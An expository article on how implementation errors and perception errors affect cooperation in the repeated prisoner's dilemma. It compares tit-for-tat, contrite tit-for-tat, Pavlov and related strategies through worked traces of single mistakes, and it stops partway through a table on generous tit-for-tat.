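# Implementation errors and perception errors in repeated cooperation

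## The repeated dilemma and the ways a move can go wrong

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly, such as neighbours, trading partners or rival states, can sustain cooperation without a contract or a court because each can respond to the other's conduct the next time they meet. Such arrangements are vulnerable to error. One party may mean to cooperate and fail to, or it may cooperate while the other believes that it did not. Either error can set off reprisals between parties who would both have preferred to keep cooperating. The two errors look much alike from outside, but a strategy that repairs the damage after one can still fail after the other, so anyone choosing a strategy needs to know which kind to expect.

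### The game

Most research on the subject uses the prisoner's dilemma. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, tells the usual story. The police hold two prisoners whom they suspect of a major crime but can convict only of a minor one. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both inform than if both stay silent.

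Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P. A lone defector gets the temptation payoff T, and the partner gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

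The donation game is a simple special case. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs to the row player are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

A defection in this game always saves the defector 1 and always deprives the partner of 3.

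Repetition changes the incentives. After each round, another follows with continuation probability w. If w = 0.95, a pair can expect to play 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 rounds. The uncertain ending matters because players who knew which round was last would have no reason to cooperate in it, so they would have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without errors, steady cooperation gives each player an expected total of 40 over those 20 rounds. A player who always defects against a partner who responds to every defection by defecting gets 3 once and nothing afterwards.

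### Four strategies

Tit-for-tat (TFT), the best-known strategy of answering in kind, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last observed move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with two computer tournaments, of 14 and 63 entries, and it won both. Ioannou (2014) points out in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner’s dilemma game* that those tournaments were free of errors, so they did not reveal TFT's main defect, which is that one mistaken defection between two TFT players starts an endless string of retaliations.

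Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) differs from tit-for-tat only in how it responds to an observed defection. It cooperates with probability g and defects with probability 1 − g.

Contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) tracks each player's standing, a label of good or bad that carries over from round to round. Herrera and Kydd (2024) give the rules in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of how states cooperate while disagreeing about the past. Both players start in good standing. Anyone who cooperates is in good standing in the next round. A player who defects while only the partner is in bad standing also keeps good standing, because that defection is a just punishment. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. A CTFT player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. A CTFT player who defects by mistake therefore accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.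 Contrition works only if both players arrive at the same labels.

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, prescribes repeating one's last move if the partner cooperated and changing it if the partner defected. This means cooperating if both players made the same move last round and defecting if they made different ones.

El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, write strategies of this kind as four numbers, one for each payoff the player could have received in the last round, in the order R, S, T, P. A 1 stands for cooperation in the next round and a 0 for defection. TFT is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1). With probabilities in place of ones and zeros, GTFT is (1, g, 1, g). CTFT does not fit this notation because a player who has just received S must also know whether the partner's defection was a justified punishment,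 which cannot be determined from the last payoff alone.

### Who knows what after an error

Ana and Ben are friends who live in different countries. Once a month each sends the other a parcel of local food that costs the sender 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. Ben always means to send his, but three things can go wrong.

He may mix up the dates and miss the last posting day. Nothing arrives, and he knows he sent nothing. This is an implementation error, in which a player does the opposite of what it intended and both players see the actual move.

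An implementation error can also go unnoticed. Ben might order a parcel for Ana on the shop's website and not notice that his payment failed. Ana gets nothing and Ben keeps his money, but he believes he sent the parcel.

In the last case the parcel arrives, but Ana mistakes it for something she ordered herself, so she thinks Ben has not cooperated when he has. This is a perception error in the ordinary sense, a misreading of the partner's move.

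| Error (Ben intended C) | Ben's actual move | Ben's belief about it | Ana's belief about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | D | D | D |
| Unnoticed implementation error | D | C | D |
| Perception error by Ana | C | C | D |

The two belief columns are identical in the second and third rows. If Ana now holds back her own parcel, Ben will see an unprovoked defection in both cases, while she will see a fair reply. The rows differ only in what happened to the food and the money. The anthropologists Boyd and Mathew (2021) therefore sort errors by whether the player who erred knows it, calling them execution errors if it does and perception errors if it does not. Their model uses perception errors. With some probability, a player who should cooperate defects but believes it cooperated, while its partner sees the defection.

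An implementation error requires only that both players agree on which move was made. Ana need not know that Ben meant well. Herrera and Kydd's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. Both governments knew which building the bombs had hit. Whether Beijing accepted the explanation is a separate matter, and it does not affect a strategy such as CTFT, which depends only on moves and standing. In their example of a misreading, a government fighting rebels takes a large rebel attack as a sign that a neighbouring state is helping them. The neighbour knows that it gave no help, but the government cannot observe aid directly and infers it from the fighting.

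Some models treat mistakes about one's own move separately. Ioannou has three independent errors: carrying out the wrong move, misperceiving one's own move and misperceiving the opponent's. An unnoticed implementation error requires the first two together. Because they are independent, if each has probability 0.05, both occur in only 0.25% of moves. In Boyd and Mathew's model, every mistaken defection goes unnoticed by the player who made it. Which model is more realistic depends on why people fail to notice their mistakes. A failed payment, for example, causes both the wrong move and the payer's wrong belief about it, so the two errors are not independent.

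How much the kind of error matters also depends on the strategy. El Seidy and colleagues let a player misread the partner's last move with probability ε and its own with probability λε, where λ will usually be below 1 because people tend to know what they did themselves. Misreading turns TFT from (1, 0, 1, 0) into (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε), exactly as an error rate of ε in carrying out moves does. TFT responds only to the partner's last move, so misreading that move has the same result as making the wrong reply, and a complete list of moves between two TFT players would not show which error was at work. Pavlov responds to whether the two players' last moves matched, and misreading either one reverses the answer, so the chance of a wrong move rises to about (1 + λ)ε. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, that is 6%, compared with 5% when the same error rate applies to carrying out moves. Misreading does not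 affect a player who always defects, but that player can still cooperate by mistake when carrying out a move.

### Records that both players see

A record can be wrong and still be shared. Suppose that Ana and Ben both rely on the courier's tracking page, and one month it wrongly shows that Ben posted nothing. Ana believes the page. Ben knows it is wrong, but he also knows what Ana has read, and she knows that he can read it too. When Ana does not send her next parcel, he knows why. If both work out standing from the page, both put Ben in bad standing, he accepts one missed parcel, and the matter is closed. This works only if Ben acts on the page even though he knows it is wrong. If he works out standing from his own memory instead, the shared record does not help.

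Game theorists call monitoring public when both players see the same signal of what happened, whether or not it is accurate, and private when each player sees only their own signal. Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Information from Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation*, apply this idea to third-party verdicts, since even an inaccurate verdict is a public signal that the two players can use to align their expectations.

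Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that the difference can matter a great deal. They distinguish misperception, the imperfect observation of an adversary's action, from misunderstanding, uncertainty about what the adversary has observed. Their game is a security dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A normal player prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, but fears that the other side may be a bad type who is always aggressive. The players take turns moving first, and the second mover sees a signal of the first move that is sometimes false.

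When both players see the signal, the probability that two normal players eventually settle on peace approaches one. A run of false signals may frighten one player into aggression. The other has seen the same signals, so they understand the fear and keep making peaceful moves until one is signaled correctly.

When signals are private, the same error can have permanent effects. The first player makes a peaceful move, the second misreads it as aggressive, and when the second player's turn to lead comes, it acts aggressively. The first player knows that the second may have misread its move, but also that the second may be a bad type. If it gives enough weight to the latter, it becomes aggressive too, which confirms what the second player already believed. This happens when errors are rare enough that an aggressive signal is strong evidence of bad character. If false signals were common, a sensible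 player would discount it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume players who care only about the current period, so their result does not apply directly to the donation game, but the two players' views of what happened can diverge there in the same way.

### Control and perception

The distinction between the two kinds of error came into the study of cooperation from research on arms races. Herrera and Kydd credit it to Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), who in *Arms Races and Cooperation* separated problems of control, a gap between what a leader orders and what the state does, from problems of perception, a gap between how the two sides see an act. The article's abstract divides the subject further, listing imperfect intelligence separately from problems of interpretation, alongside problems of control and deliberate misrepresentation. Oye's introduction to the collection in which the article appeared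 uses the terms recognition and control. According to Oye, Downs and his co-authors ran a simple simulation to test how sensitive TFT is to imperfect recognition and control.

When Oye wrote about control in 1985, he meant the factions and bureaucracies that keep a government from carrying out a strategy of reciprocity. Arms suppliers resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own, and industries that compete with imports resist lowering tariffs even when other countries would lower theirs in return. Such failures consistently err in one direction and last for years. Most later models replaced them with a small, independent chance of error in every round, an idea close to the "trembling hand" of the game theorist Reinhard Selten. This made the mathematics manageable but left out the persistent failures Oye described.

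The terms have since changed. Herrera and Kydd call the two kinds of error implementation errors and divergent perceptions, and they complain that scholars who analysed both have not always seen that a solution to one may not work for the other. The label "perception error" is especially easy to misread, because in Boyd and Mathew's model it refers to a defection that really took place.

### When the act is clear and its meaning is not

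Some disputes involve no mistake about the facts. Ben sends a parcel half the usual size, and both friends know what was in it. Ben thinks he has kept his side of the bargain, but his friend disagrees.

International politics has many such cases. Herrera and Kydd note that the order of events in the summer of 1914 is not in serious dispute, but the Allies took the German invasion of Belgium as the start of the war, while Germany took the earlier Russian mobilisation as the start. The superpowers did not agree on whether détente ruled out the Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola in the 1970s. Oye mentions the quarrel between the United States and the European Community over whether support for domestic industries amounted to an export subsidy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a more recent case, the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans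 saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation.

A disagreement about what counts as cooperation leaves the two sides with the same beliefs as a perception error, because one enters C in its history and the other enters D. Herrera and Kydd therefore model both as a fixed chance in each round that one side takes the other's cooperation for defection. However, while better observation would have shown Ana that the parcel was Ben's, it cannot settle how large a parcel has to be. For that the parties need to agree on a definition beforehand, which is the purpose of Oye's examples of codified norms and lists of banned exports. A misreading may also happen only once, while a disagreement about what counts recurs whenever the same act does, so a fixed and independent chance per round probably understates how long the disagreement lasts. Each side's reading is also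 likely to be biased. Boyd and Mathew point to a large psychological literature in which people lean towards the reading of the rules that suits them.

### Why results are hard to compare

Published studies of "noise" differ in ways that can reverse a ranking of strategies, including the direction of the errors. Herrera and Kydd let intended cooperation turn into defection or be mistaken for it, but never the reverse, because they consider such negative noise more common between states and certainly more harmful. Boyd and Mathew also allow errors in only one direction. Ioannou allows errors in both directions, and some mistakes then help the players. In the donation game, two players who always defect get nothing from each other, but if each cooperates by accident 10% of the time, each averages 0.2 a round. Accidental cooperation can also end a cycle of retaliation. Herrera and Kydd report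 that TFT came first again when Axelrod ran a tournament with misreadings in both directions, because the favourable errors ended the cycles that the unfavourable ones had started.

Assumed error rates vary just as widely. Herrera and Kydd go up to 15%, Ioannou covers the whole range from zero to one, and the laboratory experiments that Boyd and Mathew cite use 12.5% to 15%. Researchers chose these rates rather than estimating them. According to Boyd and Mathew, nobody had measured how often people misperceive each other's moves in ordinary life as of 2021.

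Models also differ in the payoffs they assign when a move goes wrong. Suppose both friends intend to cooperate, but Ana ends the month believing Ben defected. In Ioannou's model, payoffs follow the actual moves, so each friend gets 2 even if Ana misreads Ben's parcel. In Boyd and Mathew's model, Ben has actually defected, so Ana gets −1 and Ben gets 3. Herrera and Kydd give the player who misreads the sucker's payoff while the partner still gets the reward, so Ana gets −1 and Ben gets 2, a combination that isn't in the payoff table. Before anyone retaliates, the pair's joint payoff in the three models is 4, 2 and 1 respectively.

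Herrera and Kydd defend basing payoffs on perceived moves on the grounds that a perceived violation hurts more than the same loss within the rules. Poker players, for example, resent a cheat more than a lucky winner of the same sum. This is a reasonable account of grievance between states, but it fits a mislaid parcel less well. It also means that noise lowers payoffs even when both players cooperate. If each player misreads the other's cooperation 5% of the time, a round of mutual cooperation is worth an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) = 1.85 to each, compared with 2 if payoffs depended on actual moves.

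The choice also determines whether a misreading can go uncorrected. In the donation game the four payoffs are all different, so a player who knows its own move and payoff can work out its partner's move. If Ana sent her parcel and is better off by 2, Ben must have sent his, because she would be down by 1 if he had defected. She could therefore correct a misreading by counting the jars in her cupboard. Ben could likewise detect the failed order, because his bank balance would be 1 higher than he expected. A Pavlov player can choose its moves from its payoffs alone, keeping its last move after a 3 or a 2 and changing it after a 0 or a −1, so with accurate accounts it would never misread its partner.

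A model of lasting misperception must therefore prevent players from inferring their partner's actual move from their own payoffs. Herrera and Kydd do this by making each player's payoff depend on the move that player perceives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that players never observe the second mover's action and cannot work out their payoffs from what they see, and they consider this assumption harmless in their setting. Boyd and Mathew argue that in real life the costs and benefits of help vary, take different forms and depend on circumstances the other party cannot see, so a disappointing month is weak evidence of a partner's bad faith. Where benefits are regular and easy to count, a player who suspects a defection can check what it has received before retaliating.

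## Tracing one mistake through a pair of strategies

You can check by hand whether two strategies recover from an error. You start with both players cooperating, insert one error in round 1, and assume that nothing goes wrong afterwards. For every later round, you write down each player's move and whatever that player has to remember to follow their strategy. After a perception error, you need a separate record of what each player remembers, because the players no longer agree on what happened.

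If the strategies have finite memory and do not randomise, the pair must eventually repeat an earlier combination of moves and records. If that combination is mutual cooperation with nothing left to punish, the pair has repaired the error. Otherwise the same sequence repeats until another error interrupts it.

In the traces below, D* is a defection Ben made by mistake (a slip, for short), and C* is a cooperative move by Ben that Ana mistakes for a defection. Payoffs depend on the actual moves. In the running example, each cooperative move adds 2 to the pair's joint payoff, so an error lowers that payoff by 2 for every cooperative move it prevents.

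### Tit-for-tat

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben slips: Ana's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| Ben slips: Ben's move | D* | C | D | C | D |
| Ana misreads: Ana's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| Ana misreads: Ben's move | C* | C | D | C | D |

After Ben's slip, Ana defects in round 2 while Ben cooperates. Ben responds by defecting in round 3, and they keep taking turns defecting. The moves from round 2 onwards are the same if Ben cooperates in round 1 but Ana misreads it as a defection. In both cases, each player averages (T + S)/2 instead of R, which is 1 instead of 2 in the running example.

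Only a second error can end the alternation, and it may make matters worse. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, describes two TFT players who receive private signals that are occasionally wrong. If one player mistakes the other's defection for cooperation during the alternation, mutual cooperation resumes in the next round. If one mistakes cooperation for defection, both defect until another signal is wrong.

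### Contrite tit-for-tat

CTFT needs a record of standing as well as moves. After a slip, one record serves for both players.

| Round | Ana's move | Ben's move | Standing after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D* | Ana good, Ben bad |
| 2 | D | C | Both good |
| 3 | C | C | Both good |

Ana's defection in round 2 is a just punishment, so she keeps her good standing. Ben accepts it and cooperates, which restores his own good standing. Over the two rounds Ben gets 3 and then −1, while Ana gets −1 and then 3, so each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 they would have got by both cooperating throughout.

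A misreading requires two records.

| Round | Ana's move | Ben's move | Standing in Ana's record | Standing in Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C* | Ana good, Ben bad | Both good |
| 2 | D | C | Both good | Ana bad, Ben good |
| 3 | C | D | Ana good, Ben bad | Both good |
| 4 | D | C | Both good | Ana bad, Ben good |

Ana believes she is punishing Ben in round 2 and that his cooperation has restored his good standing. Ben has seen an unprovoked defection, so he punishes her in round 3. Ana sees this as a new offence by a player she had just forgiven. After round 4, the two records are the same as they were after round 2, and the cycle continues. Neither player's own record ever shows that player in bad standing.

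Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give this trace and the resulting average of (T + S)/2. TFT has the same average, so contrition gains the pair nothing after a misreading. With w = 0.95, a pair can expect another 0.95/0.05 = 19 rounds after the one in which the error occurs. If no second error restores cooperation, one misreading reduces their combined expected payoff by 38, half of what they would have earned, compared with a reduction of 4 for a slip.

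### Pavlov

A Pavlov player only has to know whether the two moves in the last round matched.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben slips: Ana's move | C | D | C | C |
| Ben slips: Ben's move | D* | D | C | C |
| Ana misreads: Ana's move | C | D | D | C |
| Ana misreads: Ben's move | C* | C | D | C |

After the slip, both players know that their moves differed, so both defect. Those moves match, so both cooperate in the next round. After the misreading, only Ana thinks that the moves differed, so she defects alone in round 2. Both players see that their moves now differ, so they both defect in round 3 and cooperate in round 4, one round later than after the slip.

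Pavlov thus recovers from either error through one round of mutual defection. Either error prevents three cooperative moves, so the pair loses 6 in total, and most of the loss falls on the partner of the player who erred. Over the two affected rounds, the player who slipped or misread gets 3 and then 0, which is 1 less than normal, while the partner gets −1 and then 0, which is 5 less. Pavlov does not compensate the partner, whereas a CTFT player who slips gives back in round 2 what it took in round 1.

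### Why contrition needs a shared history

Ana's misreading doesn't change either player's move in round 1. It first has an effect in round 2, when she defects, which looks to Ben exactly like a slip. A misreading therefore leads to the same moves as a slip by the same player one round later.

If a strategy depends only on the last round's moves, and two players using it return to mutual cooperation from every possible pair of moves, they will recover from a single misreading, because it can only shift them to one of those pairs. Pavlov meets this condition because two Pavlov players both cooperate in the next round if their last moves matched, and take one round longer if they differed. They don't need to know who erred, or whether anyone did. Romero describes the same property as the ability to recoordinate without any common knowledge of what happened.

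TFT fails the test even for slips, since it cannot restore cooperation once the players' moves differ. CTFT returns to cooperation from every combination of moves and standings, but only if the players agree on each other's standing, because the offender has to know that it is the one being punished. If Ana had defected by a slip in round 2, she would put herself in bad standing and accept Ben's punishment in round 3, and cooperation would then resume. Here Ben punishes her correctly, but Ana does not accept it because her defection was justified according to her own record.

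Ana and Ben can observe each other perfectly for years afterwards and still disagree about who is at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no strategy based on a fixed number of past moves, however large, can reproduce CTFT. When two players defect in turn, only the one who defected first is in bad standing, and that first defection may have happened before the earliest move such a strategy remembers. A single act of forgiveness would end the dispute, because a player who cooperates is in good standing in both records, but CTFT never forgives at random.

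An unnoticed implementation error, as in Boyd and Mathew (2021), *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, leads to the same moves as a misreading from round 2 onwards, but lowers the pair's total payoff by another 2 in round 1. CTFT fails here even though a player did make a mistake, because contrition requires the offender to know about the offence.

Ioannou's *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* simulated evolving populations of simple rule-following players, and its results also suggest that perception errors reduce players' success more than implementation errors do. Above a certain error rate, the populations settled on defecting unconditionally.

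### What makes contrition stable

When slips are the only errors, CTFT is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other strategy can spread once a whole population uses it. The economist Robert Sugden, who proposed CTFT in 1986, proved this assuming a small chance of a slip in every round. Under that assumption, any sequence of moves eventually occurs, so the strategy must prescribe the best reply after every sequence.

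Boerlijst and colleagues turn the proof into a procedure that works for any deterministic strategy with finitely many states. For each state, they assume no further errors and compare the total payoffs from the prescribed move and the alternative. The strategy determines the partner's moves, so each step has only two branches.

TFT fails this check. Ana has just cooperated while Ben defected by mistake, and Ben will cooperate next. If Ana follows TFT and defects, she gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth about 21 when w = 0.95. If she cooperates instead, she gets 2 every round, which is worth 40.

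Under CTFT, Ana should punish, because she gets 3 and cooperation resumes anyway. Ben has to cooperate even though she is about to defect. He gets −1 for that round and mutual cooperation afterward, for a total of −1 + 0.95 × 40 = 37. If he defects and waits a round to cooperate, he gets 0 now and faces the same choice again, for a total of 0.95 × 37, or about 35. So contrition is in Ben's interest, provided he knows that Ana considers him to be in the wrong.

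Pavlov is stable only under a condition on the payoffs:

T + wP < R + wR

The left side is the payoff from defecting against a cooperating Pavlov partner and then sharing one round of mutual defection, and the right side is the payoff from two rounds of mutual cooperation. The condition holds in the running example, where 3 < 3.9. For donation games in general it reduces to w > c/(b − c), so the benefit must be more than twice the cost however long the relationship lasts. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the condition fails for every w below 1.

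### Remorse

When temptation is too high for Pavlov to be stable, Boerlijst and colleagues offer another strategy, called Remorse. It cooperates if the player is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round, and defects otherwise. Remorse is stable when T + wP > R + wR, the reverse of Pavlov's condition, so it is not stable in the running example.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
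|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben slips: Ana's move | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Ben slips: Ben's move | D* | C | D | C | C | C |
| Ana misreads: Ana's move | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Ana misreads: Ben's move | C* | C | D | D | D | C |

After Ben's slip, he cooperates in round 2 because he is in bad standing, and Ana defects to punish him. Both are then in good standing, but they did not both cooperate in round 2, so both defect in round 3. These unjustified defections put both players in bad standing, so both cooperate from round 4.

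After a misreading, the pair cannot return to mutual cooperation. Ana and Ben both defect in round 3, but Ben regards his defection as a punishment and feels no remorse. Only Ana cooperates in round 4. After round 6, both records are the same as they were after round 2, so rounds 3 to 6 repeat indefinitely. The average payoff is (T + S + 2P)/4, or 0.5 in the running example, half of what CTFT earns after the same error.

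### The simulations

Boerlijst and colleagues simulated evolution over a million time steps or more to see which strategies populations would reach. Each strategy consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for every combination of moves and standings that can occur. Strategies that scored above average became more common, and a new random strategy appeared on average once every hundred steps. Players made the wrong move with probability 0.001. The payoffs were R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with T at either 5.5 or 3.5. Every run counted in the table began with a population that always defected.

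| Where 100 runs ended | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CTFT or mixtures close to it | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse or mixtures close to it | 21 | 0 |
| Pavlov or mixtures close to it | 0 | 20 |
| "Weakling" or mixtures close to it | 0 | 9 |

Weakling cooperates only when it is in bad standing, so a population of Weaklings alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for an average payoff of (R + P)/2. In further runs where the players took turns to move, every population ended close to CTFT.

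CTFT and Remorse earn the same against each other. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, CTFT wins more often partly because more strategies behave almost identically to it, so a random search is more likely to find one of them. The runs also provide no evidence about misreading, since every player based its choices on the same standings. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that CTFT cannot persist once mistakes in perception are possible.

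### Prudent Pavlov

At the end of their paper they propose a strategy that is supposed to withstand both errors. They call it Prudent Pavlov, and it differs from Pavlov in requiring two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. To count them, a player labels its own defections 1 or 0. Nobody else needs to know the label, and the player keeps no record of the partner's standing. The full rule is:

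| Own last move | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | D1 |
| D1 | D1 | D0 |
| D0 | D1 | C |

A defection made by mistake counts as D0.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben slips: Ana's move | C | D1 | D0 | C | C |
| Ben slips: Ben's move | D0* | D1 | D0 | C | C |
| Ana misreads: Ana's move | C | D1 | D1 | D0 | C |
| Ana misreads: Ben's move | C* | C | D1 | D0 | C |

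Boerlijst and colleagues support their claim about misreadings with this one trace, in which the error interrupts steady cooperation. They add that something similar happens when a player misreads its own move. A misreading during a recovery might be more dangerous, because the two players' private labels could stop matching. The rule is simple enough that every case can be checked.

Whatever a player misreads, each player's next move is C, D1 or D0, which makes nine possible combinations. If both players cooperate, they continue to do so. If both play D0, they cooperate next, and if both play D1, they play D0 next. If one cooperates and the other defects, both play D1 next, whether the defection was D1 or D0. If both defect with different labels, the player who chose D0 cooperates next while the other plays D0, and both then play D1. All nine combinations lead back to mutual cooperation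 within four rounds.

The claim therefore holds for any single error, including an unnoticed slip, as long as a few rounds pass before the next one. It holds for two players who both follow the rule. Whether each would want to follow it is another matter. Boerlijst and colleagues derive the stability condition

T + wP + w²P < R + wR + w²R

for slips only, and a player who may have misread its partner has a harder decision to make.

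This condition is easier to satisfy than Pavlov's. With Axelrod's payoffs, it holds whenever w exceeds about 0.62. But either error now prevents five cooperative moves instead of three and lowers the pair's total payoff by 10 instead of 6. In the running example, where plain Pavlov is already stable, the extra defections don't help two players who both follow the rule. They do limit the damage from a partner who always defects, since that partner can exploit Prudent Pavlov only every third round, compared with every second round for Pavlov.

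### When the partner uses a different rule

All the traces so far pair a strategy with itself. Two strategies that each repair slips when paired with themselves may fail to repair them when paired with each other, even if both players see every move correctly. Suppose Ana uses CTFT and Ben uses Pavlov.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's move (CTFT) | C | D | D | C |
| Ben's move (Pavlov) | D* | D | C | D |

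In round 2 Ana expects Ben to accept his punishment, but he defects because their moves differed in round 1. Ana considers this a second offence and punishes it in round 3, while Ben cooperates. Round 4 has the same moves as round 1, so the cycle repeats. Each player averages (T + P + S)/3, or about 0.67, per round.

Even similar strategies can fail to restore cooperation with each other. If Ben uses Pavlov and Ana uses Prudent Pavlov, Ben cooperates after one round of mutual defection, while Ana waits for a second. Their moves then differ, so her count starts over. Ben is exploited every other round and averages −0.5 per round, while Ana averages 1.5.

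Pavlov and, in effect, Prudent Pavlov are "all-or-none" strategies, which cooperate only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) reports that two such strategies cooperate with each other only if they have the same k. The paper proposes a strategy that instead keeps an index, which rises by one when the moves match and falls by one when they differ. Two players using it cooperate even if their thresholds for the index differ, though they cooperate most when the thresholds are equal. Anyone who cannot choose their partner's strategy should therefore trace a mistake through the actual pair of strategies.

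### Tit-for-tat combined with anti-tit-for-tat

A player who remembers the last two rounds can work out whether it has just made a mistake, so a longer memory of moves might substitute for standing. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, tested all 65,536 deterministic strategies based on the last two rounds against three requirements. Two players using the strategy must return to cooperation when slips are rare, no partner may exploit it repeatedly, and it must earn more than a partner who always cooperates. The last requirement is meant to stop unconditional cooperators from gradually spreading through the population and allowing defectors to invade.

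No rule based on a single round meets all three. Four rules based on two rounds do, and they differ only in how they respond when both players slip at once. Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers from that. It combines tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. A player normally uses tit-for-tat and switches to anti-tit-for-tat when it recognises its own error. It returns to tit-for-tat once both players are cooperating again, or if the partner defects twice in a row while the player is cooperating.

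| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben slips: Ana's move | C | D | D | C | C |
| Ben slips: Ben's move | D* | D | C | C | C |
| Ana misreads: Ana's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| Ana misreads: Ben's move | C* | C | D | C | D |

Ben knows that he slipped, so he does the opposite of what Ana did in the previous round. He defects in round 2 because she cooperated in round 1, and he cooperates in round 3 because she defected in round 2. Ana copies his previous move throughout. Ben's second defection prevents the usual TFT alternation, which would start if he cooperated in round 2. Instead, both players defect in that round, and Ben then cooperates in round 3 while Ana defects once more. Over rounds 1 to 3, each player gets a total of 2 instead of 6.

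The design also makes the repair hard to abuse. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, had noted that an opponent who recognises the pattern in Pavlov and other error-correcting rules can defect, wait for forgiveness and defect again. In the strategy of Yi and colleagues, only a player's own error starts the repair, so the partner cannot trigger it at will. In their evolutionary test against the 16 deterministic one-round rules, with slips in 1% of moves, the strategy took over practically the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting points.

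Yi and colleagues initially assume that both players know the true history, and they consider perception errors only in their closing discussion. They argue that players forget a misreading after two rounds and then remember the same history, and that from any shared history the pair eventually returns to cooperation. They conclude that the strategy is resilient if misreadings are rare enough.

The lower half of the table shows that players can eventually agree about the recent past and still fail to restore cooperation. Ana thinks Ben defected, so she defects in round 2, as TFT prescribes. When she compares her move with the rule she finds no mistake, so she never switches to anti-tit-for-tat. By round 4 the misreading has dropped out of her memory and the players agree about the last two rounds, yet they continue to alternate. Their strategy counts this alternation as normal play, so both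 keep following TFT, which has no way to end it.

The alternation continues until either player slips and makes the wrong move, after which the pair is cooperating again within two rounds. If each player slips on 1% of moves, the wait for a slip averages about 50 rounds, whereas a relationship with w = 0.95 is expected to last 20. This is why Yi and colleagues add the condition that misreadings must be much rarer than slips. When players carry out their moves reliably but often misread each other, the strategy is little better than TFT.

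Remembering a third round does not solve the problem. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic three-round rules and found more than four trillion that meet the same three requirements. They single out CAPRI, which stands for cooperate, accept, punish, recover and defect otherwise. A CAPRI player who defects by mistake accepts one punishment, and then both players cooperate. CTFT follows the same path, and no strategy that guards against exploitation can have a shorter one. CAPRI uses only the players' moves and does not track standing.

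Murase and Baek consider only implementation errors. If Ana misreads Ben in round 1, then under their action table she defects in round 2 and Ben punishes her in round 3, as under CTFT. Ana defects again in round 4. The last three rounds then fit none of the patterns for which CAPRI prescribes cooperation, and CAPRI defects in all other cases. Both players therefore defect from round 5, and each gets 0 until one of them cooperates by mistake.

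## Setting how often to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) forgives each observed defection with probability g, whereas two CTFT players do not forgive each other after a misreading. If g is too low, quarrels last a long time, and if it is too high, a partner can defect and expect to go unpunished.

### What a generous player actually does

Errors change how often a GTFT player cooperates after each of its partner's moves. Suppose Ana uses g = 1/3 and misreads Ben's move 5% of the time. After he cooperates, she reads his move correctly 95% of the time and cooperates. The other 5% of the time, she sees a defection but forgives it with probability 1/3, so she cooperates with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.967. After he defects, she cooperates whenever she mistakes his move for cooperation and a third of the time when she doesn't, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.367.

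Suppose she reads every move correctly but carries out her own move wrongly 5% of the time. After Ben cooperates, she cooperates with probability 0.95. After he defects, she may decide to forgive him and cooperate as intended, or she may decide to retaliate but cooperate by mistake. Her total probability of cooperating after he defects is 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35.

In general, for errors that are equally likely in both directions:

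| Ana's chance of cooperating | Perception errors | Implementation errors |
|---|---|---|
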